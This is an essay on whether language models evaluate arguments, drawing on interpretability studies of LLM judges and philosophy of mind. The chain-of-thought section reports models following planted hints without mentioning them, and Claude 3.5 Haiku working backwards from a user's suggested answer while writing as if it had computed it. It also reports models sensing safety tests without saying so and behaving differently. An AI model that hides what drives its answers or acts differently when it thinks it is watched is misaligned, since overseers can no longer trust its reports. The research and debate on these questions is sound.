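For each token it reads, a model calculates a long list of numbers called activations. It updates them in successive stages, called layers, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

A probe is a small program that predicts some property of the text from the activations. If h is the list of activations, a typical probe calculates

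P(property | h) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability, and researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. But the model may never use that information, just as a detective's notebook can contain the murderer's name on a page the detective never reread.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and see what happens to the output. They can add a multiple of a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv, or copy in activations from a run on a different text, which is called patching. If the verdict changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size do little, then what they changed can influence the verdict. A probe can't show this because it doesn't change the model's calculation.

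Even an intervention doesn't quite prove that a model uses a piece of information to reach its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims: that researchers can read the information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information when it reached its verdict without intervention. They claim to have shown only the first two, since an artificial change could alter the verdict through a process the model doesn't normally use.

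LLMBar is a benchmark in which the better-looking of two answers is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 model judges agreed with human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent. Much of that could be due to length, because always preferring the shorter answer scores 79.9 per cent on this benchmark. The probe still reached 68.6 per cent after the influence of length and eight other surface features was removed, compared with 50.7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

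So a judge that gives the wrong verdict may still contain information that points to the right one. But the probe learned from human labels which information to use, and choosing what matters is a large part of judging. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found a direction that carries the judges' bias towards long answers. Removing it eliminated the bias but left agreement with people unchanged, so the judges didn't start judging on merit instead. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) argues more generally that such bias is a mapping inside the model from surface cues to scores, and that researchers can alter this mapping directly.

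### Steps that the model doesn't write down

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but wrote only the answer.

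Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this more widely on newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. To find it, they averaged the effect of small changes over a thousand passages:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

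where h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ and h_final for those at the last layer. Combining J with the model's own table for turning final activations into words gives one direction per word.

One prompt concerned the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping that direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model computed the answer from the concept, and that the swap didn't work simply because the "ant" direction contains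 some "6".

Another of their experiments shows why probes aren't enough. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable from the activations in both tasks, but it influenced the output only when the model was naming an author.

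These results count against the view that a model's answer always comes from a single stored association. They are weaker evidence about how a model judges arguments, because each step could still be recalling a fact that people have written down many times. The method also looks for concepts with one-token names, and the concept "this premise doesn't support that conclusion" doesn't have one.

### A circuit for syllogisms

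When a syllogism uses letters as terms, a model has no facts about them to recall. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and a likely wrong one is B, which repeats the first premise. They measured how much more strongly the model predicted C than B.

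They then replaced the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises. Running the model on this broken text, they restored one component's activations at a time from the original run and recorded which ones brought back the preference for C. The components that mattered form what researchers call a circuit, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Early components favour B, by repeating "All A are B".
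2. Others detect that B has occurred twice.
3. One component uses this to make B less probable.
4. Later components carry C to the end of the text, where it wins.

Disabling this circuit destroyed the model's performance on syllogisms with letters, and keeping only the circuit was enough to restore it. With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The subject of the argument shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. Changing it made no difference on average with letters, but with real words it weakened the preference for the right answer by amounts that varied widely between examples. The researchers conclude that knowledge from pretraining interferes through other components. This may partly explain the belief bias found in behavioural experiments.

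The circuit responds to the link between the premises, which is what makes this argument valid, and it works for combinations of letters that the model is very unlikely to have memorised. This is more than the sceptical claim allows. But the circuit works by making a repeated term less probable, which is a shortcut. "All A are B. All C are B" also repeats B, and a model that merely avoided B might continue with "all A are C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 kinds of syllogism, all of them valid, so their results don't show whether the circuit would make this mistake. Completing an argument is also easier than judging one.

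### How believability affects verdicts on validity

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to classify syllogisms as valid or invalid. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy without a chain of thought was as follows.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
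| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The researchers measure the bias by averaging how much accuracy falls in each row when belief points the wrong way:

½ × [(100 − 61) + (98 − 68)] ≈ 35 points.

To find the cause of the bias, the researchers took a model's average activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". This gave them a "valid" direction. They computed a "true" direction in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to the activations could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. Models whose two directions were more alike also tended to show more bias.

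The "valid" and "true" directions might be similar only because both reflect a readiness to approve a text, rather than a single concept covering truth and validity. The researchers took both directions just before the model answered and sorted the examples by what it was about to say, and "valid" and "true" are both ways of approving a text. As controls, they used directions from two other classification tasks, which were much less similar to the "valid" direction. The controls rule out an effect common to all yes-or-no tasks, but not a shared readiness to approve, because neither control task asks the model to approve a claim.

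They also reduced the bias from 35 points to 7 in Qwen2.5-32B by adding a vector that separates the two tasks, but total accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. As with length bias in Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment, removing the bias did little to improve the model's judgement.

### From a premise to its conclusion

Researchers have also looked for directions in a model's activations that track whether the model represents a statement as true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found one without using labels, by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Critics replied that other features can meet this requirement, such as whether most people believe the statement. A model that tracked only that feature would fit the sceptics' description.

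Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, asked whether such directions respond to premises. In one test, they gave Llama 2 7B facts about topics such as seasons and electrons, followed by an answer to a school science question. One of the best probes gave the answer an average probability of 0.50 without the facts, 0.92 when the facts supported it and 0.10 when they contradicted it. But unrelated facts moved the probability more than half as far as relevant ones, so the probe was also responding to something besides support.

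They then moved Llama 2 13B's activations for the premises towards "false", leaving the text unchanged. Conclusions that depended on those premises became less probable, as they should, but by at most about ten percentage points. The researchers read these probabilities with the same direction they had used to move the activations, so we don't know whether the model would have answered differently.

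*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced which components of five models mattered when they gave a verdict as a rating from 1 to 5, and which mattered when they chose a label. The tasks included judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The components that mattered for both formats, which the paper calls the "Latent Evaluator", were similar across tasks as different as grammar, sentiment and comparing chatbot answers.

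To test the shared evaluator's role, Feldhus and colleagues recorded its activations when the model was giving the top rating, then inserted them while the same model was labelling a pair that didn't deserve a positive label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed 99.1 per cent of the labels in the entailment task to "entailment". In the other four models, it changed 0.7 to 4.2 per cent. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that a later stage turns the judgement into a label, and that this stage fails when the model has to choose among three labels. They accept that the inserted pattern might instead be specific to ratings. The evidence for a shared evaluator therefore looks good in Qwen2.5-7B but more tentative in the other models.

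### Is the chain of thought the basis of the verdict?

The reasons a model writes out before its verdict may mislead people about how it reached that verdict. They could leave out something that influenced it, or they could be irrelevant because the model would have given the same verdict whatever it wrote.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. A model judge told that a professor prefers the trolley objection might choose it and then write only about people's reactions to the trolley problem.

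Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning omitted how it had obtained a number. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. By tracing its activations, the researchers found that it had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

Omissions are rarer when nobody plants a hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. They counted the question pairs for which a model systematically gave the same answer to both questions and justified it each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. This test detects only contradictions, so a model could pass it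 and still leave a consistent bias out of its justifications.

All of these models are from early 2025 or before, but newer models still process things they don't mention. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations of Claude models during safety tests, even when the output didn't mention that the situation looked like a test. Suppressing these representations sometimes made the models behave worse, so an unstated assessment had affected what they did.

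Other evidence concerns whether a model's verdict depends on the reasoning it writes first. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, writing a chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 82 to 95 per cent and cut its bias from 35 points to 10. For philosophical critiques, the gain was smaller, and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with experts fairly closely without writing anything first. Tamera Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that cutting a chain of thought short or inserting a mistake often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely on others. A model that can judge a short argument immediately may well write reasons for a verdict it would have given without them.

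### Kambhampati's argument

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should stop treating this intermediate text as reasoning. Models first learn to produce it by imitating text that looks like reasoning. Reinforcement learning then usually rewards the final answer, so nothing requires the steps to be valid. The text may still help, but perhaps only because the added context makes the right answer more probable, as an odd-looking prompt sometimes does. If so, calling it "thinking" gives users unwarranted confidence in the answer.

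Their main evidence comes from small models that Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and others in the group trained on mazes and the steps a search program took to solve them. The models often reached a correct solution after writing invalid steps. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

One reply is that the maze models had never learned a human language. A model pretrained on ordinary text has seen many passages in which one step leads to the next, and may use its own steps the same way. Lanham and colleagues found some support for this. Their model lost the benefit of its chain of thought when the text was replaced with a row of dots, but kept it when the text was reworded, so the content seemed to matter, not just the extra computation or the exact words.

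Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) instead reply that if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model has to write down intermediate results and has trouble leaving them out. On this view, Chen and colleagues found so many omissions partly because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Kambhampati could answer that the text can encode these results in a form that doesn't match its ordinary meaning. That is possible, but less plausible if changing one written step changes the answer as the step's meaning would predict.

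Kambhampati is right that readable, sensible steps don't show that a model used them to reach its verdict. The maze experiment shows that a model can benefit from irrelevant steps, but it doesn't show that chatbots' steps are irrelevant. Even if a model's written reasons had no effect on its verdict, it might have evaluated the argument in its activations before it wrote the first word.

### The missing experiment

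The most direct test of the sceptical claim would change a model's representation of whether a premise supports a conclusion, leave everything else alone, and see whether the verdict follows. Schouten and colleagues propose part of this as future work, namely a probe for the relation between two sentences. A full version might look like this:

1. Write arguments in which support varies independently of the truth of the premises, the believability of the conclusion and the wording. The two sodium arguments are a start, because support and truth come apart in both. Logic can supply the labels, so nobody has to rate the arguments.
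2. Train a probe to detect support after the model has read the argument but before it sees a question. Check the probe on new subjects and new forms of argument.
3. Change what this probe detects, and confirm that probes for truth and believability at the same layer still give the same readings.
4. Ask several questions. "Does the conclusion follow?" should change from yes to no. "Could the premises be true and the conclusion false?" should change from no to yes. "Does sodium float?" should keep its answer.

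The second question in step 4 matters most. If the researchers had found only a readiness to approve, reducing it would push the first two answers both towards "no", whereas reducing a representation of support should push them in opposite directions.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Components that respond to the link between two premises | A verdict, and invalid arguments |
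| Schouten and colleagues | How true the model represents a premise as being | The relation of support, and the model's own answer |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | A direction found just before the answer "valid" | Evidence that it represents support and not approval |
| Feldhus and colleagues | The activations behind a whole rating | A separation between the support and the verdict |
| Gurnee and colleagues | One unspoken concept in a chain of two facts | The same test on a relation between claims |

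Each part of the experiment therefore has a precedent, and Gurnee and colleagues' swaps are close to the method it needs. A positive result would refute, for the arguments tested, the sceptics' premise that the process behind a verdict doesn't respond to support. A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might not represent support, or it might represent support in a form that no single direction captures, in which case the experimenters would have changed the wrong thing.

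## Is producing a sound evaluation the same as evaluating?

Even if that experiment succeeded and a model's verdicts were also reliable on arguments unlike any in its training text, some philosophers would deny that the model evaluates arguments. They think evaluating takes more than reliable verdicts but disagree about what else it takes.

### A machine that stores every answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that gives sensible replies without any intelligence. It converses by keyboard for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user's next sentence, it searches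 for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

This machine could discuss Alice and Bob sensibly for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Similarly, if it gives a good verdict on the infinity objection, a programmer evaluated the objection. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are really theirs.

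Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. A later essay of his, in the materials for MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), compares this to how the same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants. He doesn't require an intelligent being to work as people do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked very differently. He also thinks a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, rather than its builders'. He admits he can't say exactly what his own machine lacks.

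A rough count shows how large the stored list would be. Suppose the user makes 30 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. The machine needs a reply for every sequence of choices, and the number of complete sequences is

1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰.

A language model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table with one bit for each sequence, meaning "strong" or "weak", would need more than 10⁷⁶ times as many bits, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

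A model that gave good verdicts across such a range therefore couldn't be storing them separately and would have to compute them from something far more compact. But "prefer the longer argument" is also a compact rule, so a model's small size doesn't show that its verdicts depend on the premises. A model also has plenty of room to store verdicts on famous arguments, so it could look up its verdict on the trolley objection and still work out its verdict on an unfamiliar one.

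Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, thinks Block's example establishes that an unintelligent system could give the right outputs, and that how large such a system must be is a separate question. He was commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report by the philosophy news site Daily Nous on a defence of machine intelligence that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in Nature in February 2026. He adds that language models prove such a system needn't be larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. We can be confident that Block's machine is unintelligent because we know it retrieves every answer, but we need a different argument to show the same of a model too small to do that.

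### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In 1980, John Searle raised an objection that applies to any computer program. He imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook that told him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those he received. His answers could be perfect even though he understood no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. He added that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so we shouldn't assume that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

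In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) compares language models to stage magicians. However convincing the tricks become, we know they aren't magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of words, but because form usually goes along with meaning, a program can still produce text that a person might have written. Like Floridi and colleagues, he thinks that improving the program only improves the imitation.

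The usual reply is that some simulations are the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 has added 2 and 3. According to David Chalmers, a simulation is the real thing when what it simulates depends only on the pattern of causes and effects inside a system. Addition depends only on that pattern, so any system with the right pattern adds, whereas a storm also needs water.

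Checking a deduction is like addition in this respect. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", logicians have proved that

premises ⊢ conclusion if and only if premises ⊨ conclusion.

The left side means that someone can derive the conclusion from the premises by rules about the shapes of symbols. The right side means that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. This is why a proof checker can rely on form alone. Feser could answer that the logicians who designed the checker's rules understood why those rules work and the checker doesn't. That may be true, but the checker can still tell good proofs from bad ones.

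No such rules determine how much the trolley problem should count against utilitarianism. But assessing that objection doesn't seem much like a storm either, since it doesn't require anything a computer obviously lacks, as a storm requires water. If a program worked out that Bob had overlooked one of Alice's replies, Bob would have the same reason to revise his objection as if a colleague had noticed. Feser's comparison with magicians also assumes that we know the methods used, and we mostly don't know the methods language models use.

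Some evaluations resemble a third kind of case, a wedding on stage. The actors can say all the right words without getting married, because marriage depends on who says the words and what other people recognise. Similarly, an examiner's mark is official because a university appointed her, and a model that gives the same mark hasn't graded the student unless someone has given it that role. A model would need such a role to rule officially on Bob's objection, but not to work out whether the objection succeeds, which is more like addition.

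### Taking premises to support a conclusion

In 2014 Paul Boghossian proposed that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. Something like it seems necessary to rule out cases like his example of a depressive who can't think "I am having so much fun" without also thinking "there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the depressive hasn't inferred anything. A sceptic could say that a model is similar, and that Alice's word "finite" merely triggers a low score for the infinity objection.

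Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 why it is hard to say what "taking" is. In his story, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, which follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept another premise:

C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles therefore adds

D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true,

and the list never ends. If taking premises to support a conclusion meant believing a further statement like C, the thinker would need another step to get from that statement to the conclusion, and no inference could ever be completed.

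The same problem arises for a chain of thought. A model that writes "this premise supports the conclusion" has added a statement like C, but it still has to move from there to the verdict. Any reasoner must at some point move from premises to a conclusion without a further premise to justify the step. Boghossian was aware of the regress and suggested that following a rule of inference may be something we can't analyse further. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way argued in 2016 that philosophers should drop the taking condition.

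Experiments can bear on part of Boghossian's condition. The depressive would have his second thought whatever else he learned about the connection between fun and suffering, whereas a reasoner should stop drawing a conclusion when new information breaks the link, as when we learn that the migraine patients who took the drug had the mildest pain. A successful intervention on a model's internal representation of support would be more direct evidence, but whether it showed "taking" would still depend on how one understands the condition. Boghossian means something that a person does, not something that happens in one part of her brain, and experiments on a model's activations cannot decide whether that distinction matters.

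### Answering for a verdict

Robert Brandom uses the example of a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may identify red things as reliably as a person, but in his view it hasn't made a claim. A person who says "that's red" is committed to the thing being coloured, can't consistently add that it is green, and may have to give reasons if someone objects. For Brandom, understanding a claim means being able to take part in this practice, in which speakers keep track of what they and others are committed to.

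Language models do much better than the parrot. A chatbot that calls the infinity objection weak can usually give reasons, draw consequences and withdraw the verdict if someone finds a mistake. It is less clear who or what is committed to the verdict. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether a model is intelligent, and sees no natural boundary between one person's conversation with GPT-5 and another person's an hour earlier. If a chatbot calls Bob's objection weak in one conversation and decisive in the next, there may be no single speaker that has broken a commitment.

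Inframethodology's blog post *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* treats the paper's note about how it was written as a disclaimer of responsibility, and argues that this makes the text impossible to interpret. This seems too strong. A mathematician could follow and check an unsigned proof found in an old library book, even though nobody would answer for it. We may want someone to answer for a verdict before we rely on it, but that doesn't show that the verdict came from something other than evaluation.

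Researchers could test whether a model behaves like an answerable speaker by replying to its verdicts with a sound counterargument in some conversations and only "I disagree" in others. Subtracting the share of verdicts it withdraws in the second group from the share it withdraws in the first measures how much it responds to reasons rather than to disagreement. A model that withdrew 80 per cent of its verdicts in both groups would score 0, as would one that never withdrew any. But no experiment can show who should be responsible when a verdict is wrong. That is partly for people to decide, and a company could accept responsibility without changing the model.

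### Caring about being right

John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In 2019 Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea by distinguishing reckoning, which computers are extremely good at, from judgment. Someone with judgment is committed to the world and not just to her description of it. When the facts don't fit her description, she changes the description, because getting the facts right matters to her.

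One commenter on Leiter Reports similarly argues that an intelligent system must have its own goals. By this standard, a calculator is a tool because it only serves its user's goals, and so is a far more versatile system that waits for instructions. Another commenter, who has written reviews of this research with the philosopher Raphaël Millière, replies that current systems probably lack their own goals because of companies' choices, not because of a basic limit of the technology. Companies don't want their products to develop unpredictable goals, but researchers have studied agents that set goals for themselves.

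Caring doesn't guarantee good judgement. Bob may care so much about refuting utilitarianism that he overrates every objection to it. Good judgement may not require caring either, since a bored examiner who works only for the fee may mark an essay well. Cantwell Smith could answer that the examiner does care in the relevant sense if she would correct the mark after noticing that she had misread a paragraph.

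That kind of care affects behaviour, so researchers can test for it. Let p be the probability that a first verdict is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a check that would reveal any mistake. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose a judge's evaluation has a 90% chance of being right, and checking it uses up 2 points. The judge should check if a mistake would lose it 50 points, because the expected loss is 5, but not if a mistake would lose it 10, because the expected loss is only 1. Researchers could vary the stakes and see whether a model checks its work when it should, without being told to. The agents that obtained experimental results and then carried on without using them would probably do badly on this test. A model that passed would act as though being right mattered, but the test can't show whether anything actually matters to it, which depends on whether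 it has interests or feelings.

### Contact with the world

Another common requirement is that the judge's words be connected to the things they describe. A teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi explains the issue through Searle's argument that marks on a page are about something only because people read them that way, while our thoughts are about things without needing a reader. On this view, if a program only rearranges symbols by rules, its symbols have at most the meaning people give them.

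In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared learning meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters. He proposed connecting some symbols to things through the senses and defining the rest in terms of those.

Commenters on Leiter Reports disagree about a possible example. The statistician Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label parts of its body. The drawings were fairly good, but the models placed the labels more or less at random, attaching "ear" to a foot, for example. One commenter thinks this is because people rarely write down where an animal's ears are, since every child knows it from experience. Another, who works on computer vision, suspects that developers trained the parts that handle images separately and joined them to the language model later. He expects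 developers to fix the problem within one to three years.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answered Harnad's challenge in 2023. They argue that a model meets the challenge if its internal states refer to things in the world, and that this doesn't require a body or senses. On their view, a state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Text can carry the information because its writers had contact with the world. Preference tuning can select for such states because it rewards answers partly for being true.

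If this is right, human judgements help give a model's words their meaning, and relying on them in this way wouldn't by itself prevent the model from evaluating arguments. People rely on one another in a similar way. Someone who has never been to Peru can talk and reason about Lima because other people have been there.

A lack of senses seems a small handicap in assessing Bob's infinity objection. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson reports Chen and colleagues' point that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking is a poor comparison for a system with no body or initiative of its own, since he had both. Conner is right, but neither seems to help much in assessing an argument about infinite sums.

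The trolley objection is different because its force depends partly on how people react to imagined cases. A philosopher can consult her own reactions, but a model may have only other people's reports of theirs. It could still weigh those reports, as a historian weighs testimony about events she didn't witness. But if moral judgement requires having such reactions oneself, a model without them wouldn't be making moral judgements, even if its verdicts were reliable.

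Researchers could test where contact with the world helps by training one model on text alone and a matched model on text and video, then comparing their verdicts on arguments about physical objects and about infinity. If the text-only model did worse only on the arguments about physical objects, its lack of contact would limit it on some subjects but not others. That result wouldn't settle whether the model's words mean anything, because Harnad and his critics could both accept it.

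### People also learn standards from others

People's standards for judging arguments mostly come from other people. Children learn from parents and teachers what counts as a good reason, and Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, describe human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. Sceptics sometimes object that a model's standards also came from people, but if human judges depend on others in this way, that dependence can't by itself disqualify a judge. A student who has learned from her teacher to look for unstated assumptions can find one in an essay the teacher has never read, and that verdict is her own.

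A reader of Feser's post makes a similar point about meaning. People can't read minds, so they can learn a language only from the sounds, gestures and other physical behaviour of those around them. If physical form can't give a learner meaning, as Feser holds, then how children acquire it needs to be explained.

People also rely on surface cues. In a comment on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), Matthew Braham describes marking 49 answers to an ethics exam question and comparing his marks with Claude's. He noticed that he had been generous to tidy handwriting and harsh on scrawl, and that he had been more lenient at some times than at others. He thought Claude had done better. This is one person's impression from one exam question. Still, his handwriting bias, like the belief bias in Evans's experiments, doesn't show that no evaluation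 took place.

The parallel is also weaker because, as Elisa Freschi, another commenter on the Nature piece, points out, a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took a single year. That is a fair reply if the question is how well the learner now performs. But the training data of a model trained on millions of arguments is more likely to include something close to the argument it is judging, so a good verdict from it is weaker evidence that it worked the answer out than the same verdict from a judge that has read far fewer.

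Text can also leave out the reasons for a decision. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, notes on his blog that judges sometimes decide cases for political or policy reasons but mention only legal ones in their written opinions. The real reasons are then missing from the data of a model trained on those opinions, which he says is why researchers find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. This omission is a serious handicap in predicting how a court will rule, but it may be an advantage in assessing whether a legal argument is good.

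The most important difference may be that people can discover that a standard they learned is bad. Doctors used to rely heavily on comparisons between patients whose treatments other doctors had chosen. During the twentieth century, medical researchers came to see how badly such comparisons can mislead, and made random allocation the norm. Current models also rate randomised trials more highly, but they could have learned to do this from text that says such trials are better.

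Researchers could use the imaginary model trained only on text from before 1930 to test whether a model can improve on the standards in its training text. They would give it results for many treatments, some from patients whose doctors chose the treatment and some from patients assigned by coin toss, along with later evidence of which treatments worked. If the model began to give the coin-toss results more weight and could explain why, it would have improved on those standards. If it learned only that coin-toss studies were right more often, it would have found a useful cue without understanding why it works.

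Eric Schwitzgebel, whose argument is the subject of the second Daily Nous post, thinks the author's identity still matters. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he argues that readers don't have time to check everything, so the fact that an expert chose the words is evidence that a text deserves attention. This is a good reason to be wary of models whose reliability is unknown, but it would be much weaker if a model's verdicts were known to be reliable. Similarly, another commenter, Dale Miller, thinks authorship matters less once a leading journal has accepted a paper.

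### The case for saying that models think

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They begin with ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, and knowing something involves believing it, so they think we should accept that models have the other mental states too unless there is a good reason not to. They reject arguments that models can't think because they lack a body, grounding or some other feature, since those arguments rely on disputed theories of what a mind needs.

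By the same reasoning, a model that finds the flaw in Bob's objection has evaluated the objection. However, Block's machine also answers questions in the ordinary sense. Cappelen and Dever could say that we stop describing it that way once we learn about the stored conversations. But then an ordinary description is only a starting point, which we may reject because of what happens inside the system.

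Millière and Cameron Buckner are more cautious in their two-part introduction to language models from 2024, treating Block's machine as a possibility that researchers need to rule out by studying models' internal workings. They also warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to deny that a system has some ability just because one can describe the system in simpler terms. An example is denying that a piano can produce harmony because it consists of hammers hitting strings. The random-walk argument has the same weakness.

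Several commenters on Leiter Reports object that models can only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples they have seen. The commenter who has worked with Millière replies that interpolation is hard to define for data with many dimensions. For a rough illustration, suppose a text has 10,000 independent features, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of falling within the range covered by the training text. The chance that all of them do is

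0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. Nearly every new text would then count as extrapolation in at least one respect. This makes "models only interpolate" a poor objection, but it also means that being new in some respect proves little.

Chen and colleagues base their case on behaviour. They argue that because we can't look inside other people's heads, we infer understanding from what people say and do, and that we should treat machines the same way. According to Johnson, they describe increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and the second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads. They think current models have reached both. Revolutionary discoveries are a higher level, which they don't require because few people make any.

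In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) replies that the two cases differ. He argues that we have no explanation of people's intelligent behaviour that leaves out their intelligence, whereas we know that models predict tokens by statistical optimisation, which he thinks is enough to explain theirs. He would accept that a model had general intelligence only if it did something its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. But a model does everything by predicting tokens, so nothing it did could meet this condition. A complete description of a person's neurons would also explain everything she said, yet we wouldn't conclude that she didn't think. Bergen, one of the four authors, also disputes how much we know about these systems. He told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

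In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they had never seen the photograph before. Nobody thinks this means the pigeons could reason about people in general. The example is a good reason not to infer too much from a narrow test. But a process can differ from ours and still be evaluation, as Block's Martians show. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also questions the assumption that minds can be ranked on a single scale. A model might be better than most people at noticing an invalid step and worse at noticing when it doesn't know something.

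In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, which Block defines as the view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role inside a system. A functionalist can therefore agree that Block's machine doesn't think, because its stored conversations don't play the roles that beliefs and reasons play in us. Functionalism allows that a computer could evaluate arguments, but it doesn't imply that producing good verdicts is enough to count as evaluating them.

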